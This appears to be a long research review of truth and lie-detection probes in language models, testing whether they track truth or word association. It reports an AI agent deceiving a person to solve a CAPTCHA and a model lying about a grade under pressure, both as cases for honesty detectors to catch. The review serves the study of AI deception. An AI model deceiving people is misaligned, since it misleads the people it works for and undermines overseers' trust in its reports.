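# Truth versus association in language model representations, and what it means for lie-detection probes

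## What a truth probe reads, and how association could pass for truth

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. Researchers build such probes because language models write false statements fluently, sometimes even when their internal state contains the correct answer. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case, documented by OpenAI, in which an agent running on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps automated programs off websites) by posing as someone with impaired vision. The agent's working notes revealed the lie, because it had written there that it should not reveal it was a robot. A detector that works from the model's internal state would not depend on such notes.

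Language models learn by predicting text, and text shows which words occur together much more directly than it shows which claims are true. For example, "Paris" and "France" appear together very often in writing, so the two names are strongly linked in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". This link is called association, which means how strongly two terms go together in the training text, regardless of what is claimed about them.

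| Statement | True? | Strong association between the names? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

The columns agree in the two affirmative rows. A probe that measured only association would label both statements correctly, and a researcher who tested it only on these statements could not tell whether it measured truth or association.

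### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations consists of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The running sum across layers is called the residual stream.

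Information in these models flows only forward along the text. The activation for "Paris" at the start of a sentence contains nothing about the country that comes later, so researchers usually take the activation at the end, often at the full stop. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes came from the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran a related check on small models, using pairs of sentences that differ in their last word. Before the first layer had computed anything, the method could not tell true from false when the sentences ended in a full stop, as expected, but it scored slightly above chance when they didn't, because it was picking up the identity of the last word.

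Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general recipe: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. A linear probe is the simplest version. In the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probe subtracts the average training activation μ from an activation h and multiplies the result by a learned vector w:

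score(h) = w · (h − μ)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), then turns the score into a probability. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction. If the training labels were "true" and "false", w is a truth direction.

### Fitting the direction

Logistic regression, the usual way of finding w, adjusts the vector step by step until the probe gives the correct labels as high a probability as it can. Difference in means is cruder and needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of the true examples, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

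θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Logistic regression and difference in means can disagree even on clean data. Suppose another feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not quite perpendicular to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression then tilts w to cancel the interference. This improves classification, but w no longer points along the truth direction. Difference in means avoids this because the other feature has the same average among true and false statements, so it drops out of the subtraction.

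It does not drop out if it goes along with truth in the training data. Write an activation as

h = t·u + a·v + r

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, a is +1 for strong association and −1 for weak, u and v are the directions along which the model represents the two, and r is everything else. In affirmative statements like those in the table, a always equals t. If r averages out, the difference in means is 2(u + v), a blend of truth and association. Now suppose that the model does not represent truth at all, so that u is zero. The difference is then 2v, and it still separates the training statements. Logistic regression is in no better position, because the labels reward any weight on v exactly as much as weight on u. Marks and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves, naming "close association", of the kind that links Beijing and China, as a feature that a model might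 represent at an intermediate stage and that a probe might pick up.

Their datasets do guard against cruder shortcuts. In the statements about cities, they drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score means little until we know how well simple features of the input would do alone. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, against what the input text alone predicts. Some of their claims held up, while the text largely explained others. Such a comparison can expose giveaways in the wording of the statements, but not association, which comes from the model's training text. A classifier that sees only the words "Paris" and "France" can't tell how often they occur together elsewhere, but the model's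 activations may well carry that information.

### AUROC

Most results in this field are reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If three true statements score 4, 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

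A value of 0 is complete inversion, meaning the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. This is very informative, because a probe with no relevant information would score near 0.5. A probe that read only association would score 1 on the affirmative rows of the table and 0 on the negated ones, and Poulis and colleagues found values near 0 on negated statements in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

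AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", but the result depends on which statements are compared. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), which looks at selected components inside a model's layers, the truthful answer to a question differed from the untruthful one in a consistent direction. But each question had its own baseline, so the two groups overlapped when the answers to many questions were pooled. A signal can therefore be reliable within pairs and still give a mediocre AUROC over a whole dataset.

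### What it means for geometry to track truth

The claim that a model's "geometry tracks truth" can mean three different things. It can mean that statements with nearby activations have the same truth value. It can also mean that some direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones, however the statements are arranged along other directions. The strongest version is that the model uses this direction when it produces its output.

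A probe can separate true statements from false ones even when a true statement's activations are more similar to those of a false statement than to those of another true one. For example, suppose activations consist of just three numbers, two for the topic and one for truth. A true statement about cities is (10, 0, 1), a false one about cities is (10, 0, −1), and a true one about chemistry is (0, 10, 1). The standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine is 0.98 between the two statements about cities, but only 0.01 between the two true statements. Truth barely affects the cosine here because the third number accounts for about one per cent of each vector's squared length, yet that number alone sorts the statements without error.

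Real activations can look much like this. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation among activations in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along the truth direction. For simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the share was 17%, compared with 29% along a single perpendicular direction. For statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", it was only 3.3%, although probes separated true from false almost perfectly for both kinds of statement. For one-step sums, the share was about 1%, and the probe still did well.

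Text encoders turn a whole text into one vector, and the similarity between two such vectors can also fail to reflect a negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and found a cosine of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 after one of them was negated. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the field's definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and ignores negation. The vectors may still encode the negation, however. In the text encoders of vision-language models, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifts the vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. These figures do not carry over to the residual stream of a language model, which is a different kind of representation. But they do show that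 a high cosine between a sentence and its negation is weak evidence that a model has failed to represent the difference.

Statements with similar representations sometimes share a truth value, mostly when the experimenter has removed other differences between them. Marks and Tegmark built datasets with one template and one topic each, and in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B the true and false statements separated along the two directions of greatest variation. This separation is partly due to the design of the datasets. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". Vicidomini also controls for topic and wording, by subtracting the activations of paired statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The subtraction cancels what the statements share and leaves mainly what truth contributes, along with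 any other difference between them. One such difference may be that "Sun" is more closely associated with "star" than with "planet".

Garg notes that a probe can decode information that plays no part in the model's computation, so separation alone doesn't show that the model uses what the probe decodes. To test for use, researchers change the activations along a direction and observe the output. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) did this for directions that represent how desirable a situation is. The direction from logistic regression gave the most accurate classification, but strengthening or suppressing it barely changed the model's behaviour. The difference in means did well at both classifying and changing behaviour. Even when changing a direction alters the output, the direction could still represent association rather than truth, since a model could rely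 on association to answer true-or-false questions.

### Falsehoods, errors and lies

A falsehood is a statement that does not match the world. A model that states a falsehood it holds to be true has made a sincere error. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model itself holds to be true, and it need not be false. For example, a model that holds Sydney to be the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in order to mislead has lied, even though its answer is true. ("Holds" is shorthand for whatever information inside the model settles the question, and does not imply human-like belief.) Zou and colleagues draw the same distinction between truthfulness, meaning that the output matches the facts, and honesty, meaning that it matches the model's own beliefs.

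Some falsehoods don't fit either label well. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". "Smallest" is a plausible continuation, but it leaves few true endings, and GPT-4 finished the sentence with a false one, though it may have had the right fact available all along.

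A truth probe should flag statements that the model represents as false. It can therefore detect a lie, and it should also flag a false sentence that a user typed. It should miss a sincere error, because the model represents that error as true. An honesty probe should respond only when the model's answer contradicts what the model represents as true, and not to sincere errors or other people's falsehoods.

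Truth probes and honesty probes also face different confounds. Researchers fit truth probes to labelled statements, where the label may correlate with association, and honesty probes to instructions or answers, where it may correlate with obedience. Marks and Tegmark set aside the case of a model that is told to answer incorrectly and replies that Paris is in Egypt. They class this false reply as compliance, and a probe fitted to such replies might detect the instruction rather than dishonesty.

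### Two early detectors

Azaria and Mitchell wanted to warn users about false output, either by marking a doubtful statement or by having the model replace it. They reasoned that a model needs some internal record of truth to predict text well, since a correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than "The Earth orbits the sun". They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained a small nonlinear neural network on the activations. They always tested this classifier on a topic absent from its training, which made it harder to succeed by learning facts about one subject. Average accuracy was 71% with the model OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA-2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples, gave results little better than chance.

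The results were weaker on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written. The best layer reached 64% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.76, and accuracy rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell chose a better cut-off using part of the data. A handful of further examples give mixed evidence on whether the classifier relied on association. It rejected "The Earth is flat" even though that phrase must be common in training text, but it also rejected the true statement "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which uses a very rare word for a basketball player. Despite the paper's title, the experiment tested for falsehood, not lying, because the labels recorded whether statements were true.

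Zou and colleagues studied lying more directly. They took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, had a model process them under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and extracted the main direction of difference between the two sets of activations. This honesty direction distinguished the two conditions in over 90% of held-out cases. By summing scores across the middle 20 layers, they built a lie detector that scores every token. In one demonstration, the model played a student who got a D− and threw away the teacher's gradebook. When told that it had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector's scores rose.

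The detector's readings also went up on the words "say that I did better", in a passage where the model had just reported its grade correctly and was discussing the temptation to lie. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the detector responds to thoughts about lying as well as to lies. Their similar detector for immorality reacted to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless output. They suggested that it reacted because the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the detector may not reliably track intent. They thought this explanation might also apply to the honesty readings.

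## Evidence from corpus statistics: why opposites and co-occurring words lie close together

Researchers can measure association without a language model by counting which words occur near each other in a large body of text. The practice rests on the distributional hypothesis, put forward by the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Such counts carry some information about the world. For example, people write about eating apples more often than about eating bricks. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites earlier work in which the frequency of verb-object pairs in web text correlated somewhat with people's judgements of how plausible the pairs were.

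### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association because a word like "the" occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

Here P(w) is the probability that a short window of text contains the word w, and P(w, c) is the probability that it contains both w and c. Suppose a corpus has a million windows, of which 1,000 contain "Paris" and 2,000 contain "France". By chance, the two words would share 2 windows. If they actually share 200, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). If "Japan" is as common as "France" but shares only one window with "Paris", its PMI with "Paris" is −0.7. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as expected by chance.

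Negated sentences raise the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between two words as much as affirmative ones do. PMI also ignores word order, so "a dog is an animal" and "an animal is a dog" contribute equally to the association between "dog" and "animal", though only the first is true.

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one vector for each word, known as its embedding. For every pair of neighbouring words w and c in the text, the most widely studied version of the program also pairs w with k words drawn at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product v(w) · u(c) is high for real pairs and low for random ones. (Each word has a second vector, u, for its role as a neighbour.)

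Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 what this training converges to. Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text and m times among the random draws. The logistic function turns the dot product x into a probability that the pair is real, and the best value for that probability is n/(n + m), which corresponds to x = log(n/m). If the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, m is k times the number of co-occurrences expected by chance. Therefore

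v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example above, with k = 15, "Paris" and "France" occur together 200 times in the text and about 30 times among the random draws. The dot product should then be log(200/30) = 1.9, which is the PMI of 4.6 minus log 15, or 2.7. Training therefore factorises the table of shifted PMI values, rewriting one huge table as the product of two much smaller ones. The match is only approximate, because a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce a table with a column for every word in the vocabulary. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues measured the gap between dot products and PMI in trained vectors in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021). The gap was not negligible, but it shrank considerably when they subtracted the frequency-weighted average word vector.

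The equation explains why words that occur in the same contexts end up close together, even if they never co-occur. If "hot" and "cold" have nearly the same PMI with every neighbour, their vectors have nearly the same dot product with every u(c). The difference between the two vectors is then almost perpendicular to all the neighbour vectors, and since those point in all directions, the difference must be small.

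### Circles, maps and family trees

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives much more detailed geometry from the same counts, starting from a measure closely related to PMI. If r is the ratio inside PMI's logarithm, this measure is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is close to PMI when r is near 1 and levels off at 2 for very strong associations. In the version of word embeddings the paper analyses, the dot product between two words' own vectors approximates this measure, so words that often occur together are drawn closer, as well as words that share contexts.

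Karkada and colleagues' main example is the months of the year. How often two months occur together in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. Because of this regularity, the main components of a table of their co-occurrences are sine and cosine waves, and the leading pair places the twelve months on a circle. The researchers found this circle both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

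They then deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The information came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Simple attempts to control for association may therefore fail. Even if an experimenter removed every text that mentions both Paris and France, words such as "Louvre" might still link the two.

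Embeddings learned from co-occurrence also contain rough maps and timelines. Karkada and colleagues could use a linear probe to decode a year's number from its embedding, and the main components of the embeddings of 48 US states varied smoothly across the map. So a probe can recover a real fact about the world from vectors trained only on which words occur together. Truth probes are often trained on statements about cities. On such a map, "Paris" would lie near "France" and far from "Japan", and a probe could sort affirmative statements by that distance.

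Even categories that look logical can emerge from word co-occurrence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied "is a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal, taken from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. Words closer together in the WordNet hierarchy occur together more often. In their fit to a small tree of organisms, each extra step through the tree cut the average association to about 29% of its previous value. They proved that, with any steady decline of this kind, the largest components of the embeddings first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish.

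Nava and Wyart found the same pattern in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to score possible next words. Other researchers had noticed that the difference between a narrower concept and a broader one (bird and animal, say) is nearly perpendicular to the broader concept in such a model. They had explained this as a requirement for changing one concept without disturbing the other. Vectors that Nava and Wyart built from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone showed nearly the same arrangement, so it is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

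The mathematics in both papers covers embeddings with one fixed vector per word, whereas a language model's activations also depend on the preceding words. Karkada and colleagues give the example of "May", which is ambiguous by itself. When the prompt made clear that it meant the month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer, which their theory doesn't explain.

### Why opposites get similar vectors

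"Hot" and "cold" both describe water, weather and food, and one can replace the other in most sentences without making them ungrammatical or odd. Synonyms are interchangeable in the same way, so a method that compares words by their contexts has trouble telling opposites from synonyms. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, note that such methods return both "conventional" and "informal" as words related to "formal".

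Nguyen and colleagues trained word2vec on 14.5 billion words of web text and tested whether the cosine between two words' vectors could separate synonyms from antonyms. On 2,100 pairs of adjectives, nouns and verbs, half of them synonyms and half antonyms, the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the word class. The cosines had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings in SimLex-999, a test set designed to measure similarity in meaning rather than association.

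The corpus does contain information about which words are opposites. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", "rumor" occurs only with "informal" and its synonyms, and "issue" occurs with both groups. They also cite Dekang Lin and colleagues (2003), who filtered out opposites by looking for phrases such as "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", and Silke Scheible and colleagues (2013), who showed that even a simple model of word contexts can separate antonyms from synonyms if it uses the right features. Plain cosine similarity fails to separate them because it gives weight to every context, and most contexts, like "issue", occur with both opposites.

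Many fixes therefore bring in outside knowledge about which words are opposites. Saif Mohammad and colleagues (2013) used a thesaurus, treating words in the same category as close in meaning and words in contrasting categories as opposites. Nguyen and colleagues collected 363,309 pairs of synonyms and 38,423 pairs of antonyms from WordNet and the online dictionary Wordnik, and added a term to word2vec's training objective that uses these pairs to emphasise contrasting contexts. The AUROC rose to 0.90 for adjectives, 0.81 for verbs and 0.72 for nouns, and the correlation with human similarity ratings rose to 0.59. The dictionary pairs play much the same role as the labels used to train a truth probe, since they pick out a distinction that the data contain but overall similarity hides.

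### Subtracting the shared category

If opposites are close because they share a category, removing what they share should reveal the contrast. Naito and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They define the opposite of a word within a category by its contexts: wherever the word becomes less likely, relative to the rest of the category, its opposite becomes more likely. Under some simplifying assumptions, it follows that once the category's average vector has been subtracted, the opposite points in exactly the reverse direction:

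v(opposite of w) − v(A) ≈ −[p / (1 − p)] · (v(w) − v(A))

Here v(A) is the frequency-weighted average of the word vectors in category A, and p is the share of w among all occurrences of words in A. Before any subtraction, the cosine between "love" and "hate" in standard word2vec is about 0.5, so their vectors are fairly similar.

For a category of just two words, however, the formula is true by arithmetic. The average of two vectors lies halfway between them, so subtracting it from each leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, whether the words are "hot" and "cold" or "hot" and "shoe". The formula is informative only for larger categories, where the direct evidence from Naito and colleagues is a single picture of the embeddings of the numbers from −9 to 9. In it, 1 and 9 lie in opposite directions from the average of the positive numbers, but on the same side of the average of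 all the numbers, with the negative numbers on the other side.

So the result depends on which category the experimenter subtracts. Naito and colleagues make the same point with "mother", whose opposite is "father" among parents and "daughter" in the relation between parent and child. The formula also doesn't imply that different pairs of opposites differ along the same direction. The direction from "cold" to "hot" could be unrelated to the direction from "poor" to "rich". A truth direction has to be shared across pairs, because it must separate true from false in many pairs of statements, and subtracting each pair's average doesn't create a shared direction.

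### Opposites and associations inside language models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether modern models have the same difficulty with opposites. They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, unrelated words, words with a more general term ("dog" and "animal") and words with a more specific term ("dog" and "beagle"). They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a linear probe to classify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe could not score well by memorising words.

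In the middle layers of all three models, the average cosine similarities for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words were nearly identical, so the measure was almost useless for telling them apart. The probes still recovered the relations, and did so better in larger models.

| Model | Size | Antonyms, best layer | Synonyms, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.49 |
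| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The figures are the probe's accuracy on each type of pair when choosing among five relations. Antonyms, which similarity measures handle poorly, were the easiest relation for the probes to identify. The comparison with the cosines is imperfect because Diera and Scherp computed them without the surrounding sentences. Spelling may also have helped with the antonyms, since many English opposites differ only by a prefix, like "formal" and "informal". Still, the models had clearly kept the distinction despite the near-identical cosines.

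Diera and Scherp also tested whether the probes detected more than a link between two words. They swapped the words, which changed the right answer from "more specific" to "more general". A probe that detected only an undirected link could not distinguish the two orders. In Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on one of these relations after the swap, and from 0.89 to 0.65 on the other. The model therefore encodes direction to some extent, but the probe relies partly on something that does not reverse with the word order. Diera and Scherp also shifted the probe's answers by changing selected features of the activations, most reliably in Llama 3.1. They measured the effect on the probe and not on the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these features.

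*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely the geometry inside language models follows association. Psychologists measure association in people by giving them a word such as "dog" and recording what comes to mind, perhaps "cat" or "leash". Schiekiera and colleagues gave this task to eight language models, using 5,000 common nouns. In a second task, the models picked the two words most closely related to a cue from a set of 16. The researchers counted words as similar if they drew similar responses, and compared these similarities with the cosines between the models' activations for the same words.

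The average correlation was 0.43 for the multiple-choice task and 0.18 for free association. For FastText, a set of word embeddings learned from co-occurrence, it was 0.20. The average geometry of the other language models was the best match, at 0.74. The two tasks measured the models' own associations, so their correlations don't show how well the activations match human associations. The free-association figure is low partly because open-ended answers are spread over a huge vocabulary and rarely overlap, which makes the resulting similarities noisy. The FastText figure is harder to explain that way. FastText similarity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the models' similarities, so the models' geometry is not simply a copy of standard word embeddings.

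### Co-occurrence and the recall of facts

The evidence so far concerns single words. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, come closer to factual statements. They studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, and asked when a model represents a relation in a simple linear form. For a linear relation, one matrix W and one vector b turn the activation s of any subject into a good approximation of the activation o from which the model produces the answer:

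o ≈ W s + b

Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in s alter o. They then used the formula to edit the subject's activation. For example, if a model correctly gave the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument, they would try to change its output to "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

They compared the scores with how often the subject and object occur in the same stretch of training text. Two of the models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, have public training data, so they could count co-occurrences across about 2 trillion tokens and at eight points during training. The correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the frequency of the object alone.

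Relations above a certain average number of co-occurrences had causality scores above 0.9, almost regardless of the stage of training. The threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, though three models are too few to establish this.

A model can also learn facts without representing them in this linear form. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for that relation in OLMo-7B was 44%. But the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few worked examples, so testing only for the linear map would underestimate what it has learned about stars.

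The link between frequency and linear form is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use causality and related scores to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text. These estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. But the scores for an individual fact are of little use for estimating how often its subject and object occur together, since those estimates were barely better than guessing the average.

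These results concern how a model retrieves an answer, and W is not a truth direction, which has to classify complete statements. The correlation also fits two accounts of what a truth probe detects. Frequent co-occurrence may help a model learn a fact, which it can then compare with the statement it is given, or the probe may respond to the strength of the association itself. Under both accounts, the probe should work best for well-known facts, so good results on capitals and famous cities don't show which account is correct.

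### What word vectors can express about truth

Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, ran a simple test of whether embeddings can be useful for anything that depends on truth, given how closely they follow co-occurrence. The test used predicates such as "is a bird", which are true of some words and false of others. The 300-dimensional vectors came from word2vec and from GloVe, a similar method. One set of predicates came from features that people had listed for everyday concepts, and the other from WordNet categories.

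Quigley distinguishes two things a linear readout might do. It might separate the words, so that every bird scores above some threshold and everything else below it, or it might return the truth value itself, exactly 1 for every bird and 0 for everything else. Suppose four words lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a predicate is true only of the last two. A threshold at 2.5 separates them, but no straight-line formula gives the values 0, 0, 1, 1. In the real embeddings, most predicates were separable, but none had an exact readout.

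The separability result is weaker evidence than it seems for the smaller set, which has only 532 words for 300 dimensions. Unless the points are arranged in some special way, a flat boundary can then separate the words correctly under more than 99% of all possible labellings, including meaningless ones. The WordNet test with GloVe used 6,271 nouns, which makes accidental separation much less likely, at least for large categories. Quigley also treats prediction for words left out of the fitting as a separate question, because success on the fitted words proves little about it, just as a probe's accuracy on its own training statements proves little about new ones.

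Exact readout failed even though the vectors had enough dimensions for it. The 76 predicates in the smaller set need at most 77 dimensions, and 300 were available. When Quigley required the vectors to give exact truth values for every predicate, they could still keep 98 to 99% of their original variation for the smaller set and 80 to 83% for WordNet. A geometry learned from co-occurrence can therefore be very close to one that also gives every truth value correctly, even though ordinary training never produces the exact one.

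The closeness of "hot" and "cold", or of "Paris" and "France", therefore doesn't rule out a truth direction. Quigley's predicates don't establish one either, since "is a bird" classifies words rather than statements. The word2vec vectors for "Paris" and "France" are the same in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". To separate the two statements, a model has to combine the words into a representation of the whole claim. It might learn to do this from text alone if true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements.

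## Evidence from small models trained on controlled text

A model trained on ordinary text may learn to represent truth, association, writing style and the reliability of sources, which makes it hard to tell which of them a probe detects. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training text themselves, so that they know every regularity in it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether a truth direction can arise from prediction alone. They start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model can better predict what comes next by inferring whether the text so far is true.

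### Why it pays to infer truth

Each training sequence has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. For each sequence, the generator draws a hidden bit that equals 1 with probability ρ. If the bit is 1, both attributes are correct. If it is 0, the generator picks both at random from the full list. The bit never appears in the text, but a model that has memorised the capital of France can infer the bit from the first two tokens.

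Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the list of attributes is very long. A model that knows all the facts but ignores the first pair has to hedge when it predicts y′. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of 0.8 and spread the rest evenly. The training loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so hedging costs 0.32 bits on a true sequence (−log₂ 0.8). On a false one it costs 2.32 bits (−log₂ 0.2), on top of the unavoidable cost of guessing a random attribute. A model that infers the bit avoids both costs, and saves 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits on average. In general, the saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

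H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving peaks at 1 bit, when half the sequences are true. Most of the experiments used a ρ of 0.99, where the saving is only 0.08 bits.

### From recall to a linear separation

To see how a model could compute the bit, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced it to a single layer that averages over the tokens so far with equal weight. Every token has its own coordinates, which makes the trained weights easy to interpret. After training, the layer responds to a subject by adding the attribute it recalls and subtracting the subject. It responds to an attribute by adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting the attribute:

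- France → + Paris − France
- Paris → + France − Paris
- Rome → + Italy − Rome

These contributions cancel for "France Paris", but "France Rome" leaves four terms: Paris, −France, Italy and −Rome. In practice the terms can have different weights, so they may cancel only partially, but a true pair still leaves a shorter vector than a false one.

The activations for true and false pairs differ in length, but no truth direction separates them yet. Each token contributes the same terms whatever its partner, so the activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any linear score therefore gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false ones, so it can't rank both true pairs above both false ones.

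Normalisation, a standard step in language models that rescales each activation to a fixed length, solves this problem. If the rest of the activation consists of one unit for the current token and one for its position in the sequence, and each leftover term also has size 1, the activation has length √2 for a true pair and √6 for a false one. Dividing by the length makes the position coordinate 0.71 for the true pair and 0.41 for the false one, so a probe could separate true from false by reading that coordinate alone.

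The rescaling also improves the prediction of y′. After a true pair, the recalled attribute of x′ is larger relative to its competitors, so the model predicts it with more confidence. After a false pair, the recalled attributes of the two subjects tie, so the model spreads probability more evenly.

### Memorisation comes first

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false sequences. Truth became linearly readable quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting a correct attribute after a false pair. Linear probes did no better than chance on activations before normalisation,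 but worked after it.

The rarer the false sequences were, the later the truth direction appeared. It still emerged when only one sequence in a thousand was false, but not when all were true, because the model then learned to attend only to the current subject and lost the information about the first pair. In the simplified model, which can't redirect its attention, the truth direction appeared even without false sequences in training. So the separation can be a by-product of recall in a model whose training never rewarded telling true from false.

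The same two phases appeared with natural language. CounterFact is a collection of statements of simple facts, such as which language a person speaks. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then joined statements in pairs that were both true or both false. They trained small transformers of 2 to 9 layers on these pairs. By the end of training, a linear probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly.

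Pythia-6.9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, has public checkpoints from throughout its training. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how often the model completed a CounterFact statement correctly and how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false.

| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
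| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Here the probe improved alongside recall, with no sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps exposing a real model to new facts. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that normalisation creates it. The link between recall and truth encoding may therefore carry over to larger models even if this mechanism does not.

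### Tests on news articles and Llama-3-8B

The hypothesis requires false statements to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether the text presents each event as having happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% against 0.044%). But an article that correctly reports that two companies did not merge contains a "false" event under this labeling, even though its claim is true. The result therefore shows that events reported as not having happened cluster, which is only weak evidence that false statements do.

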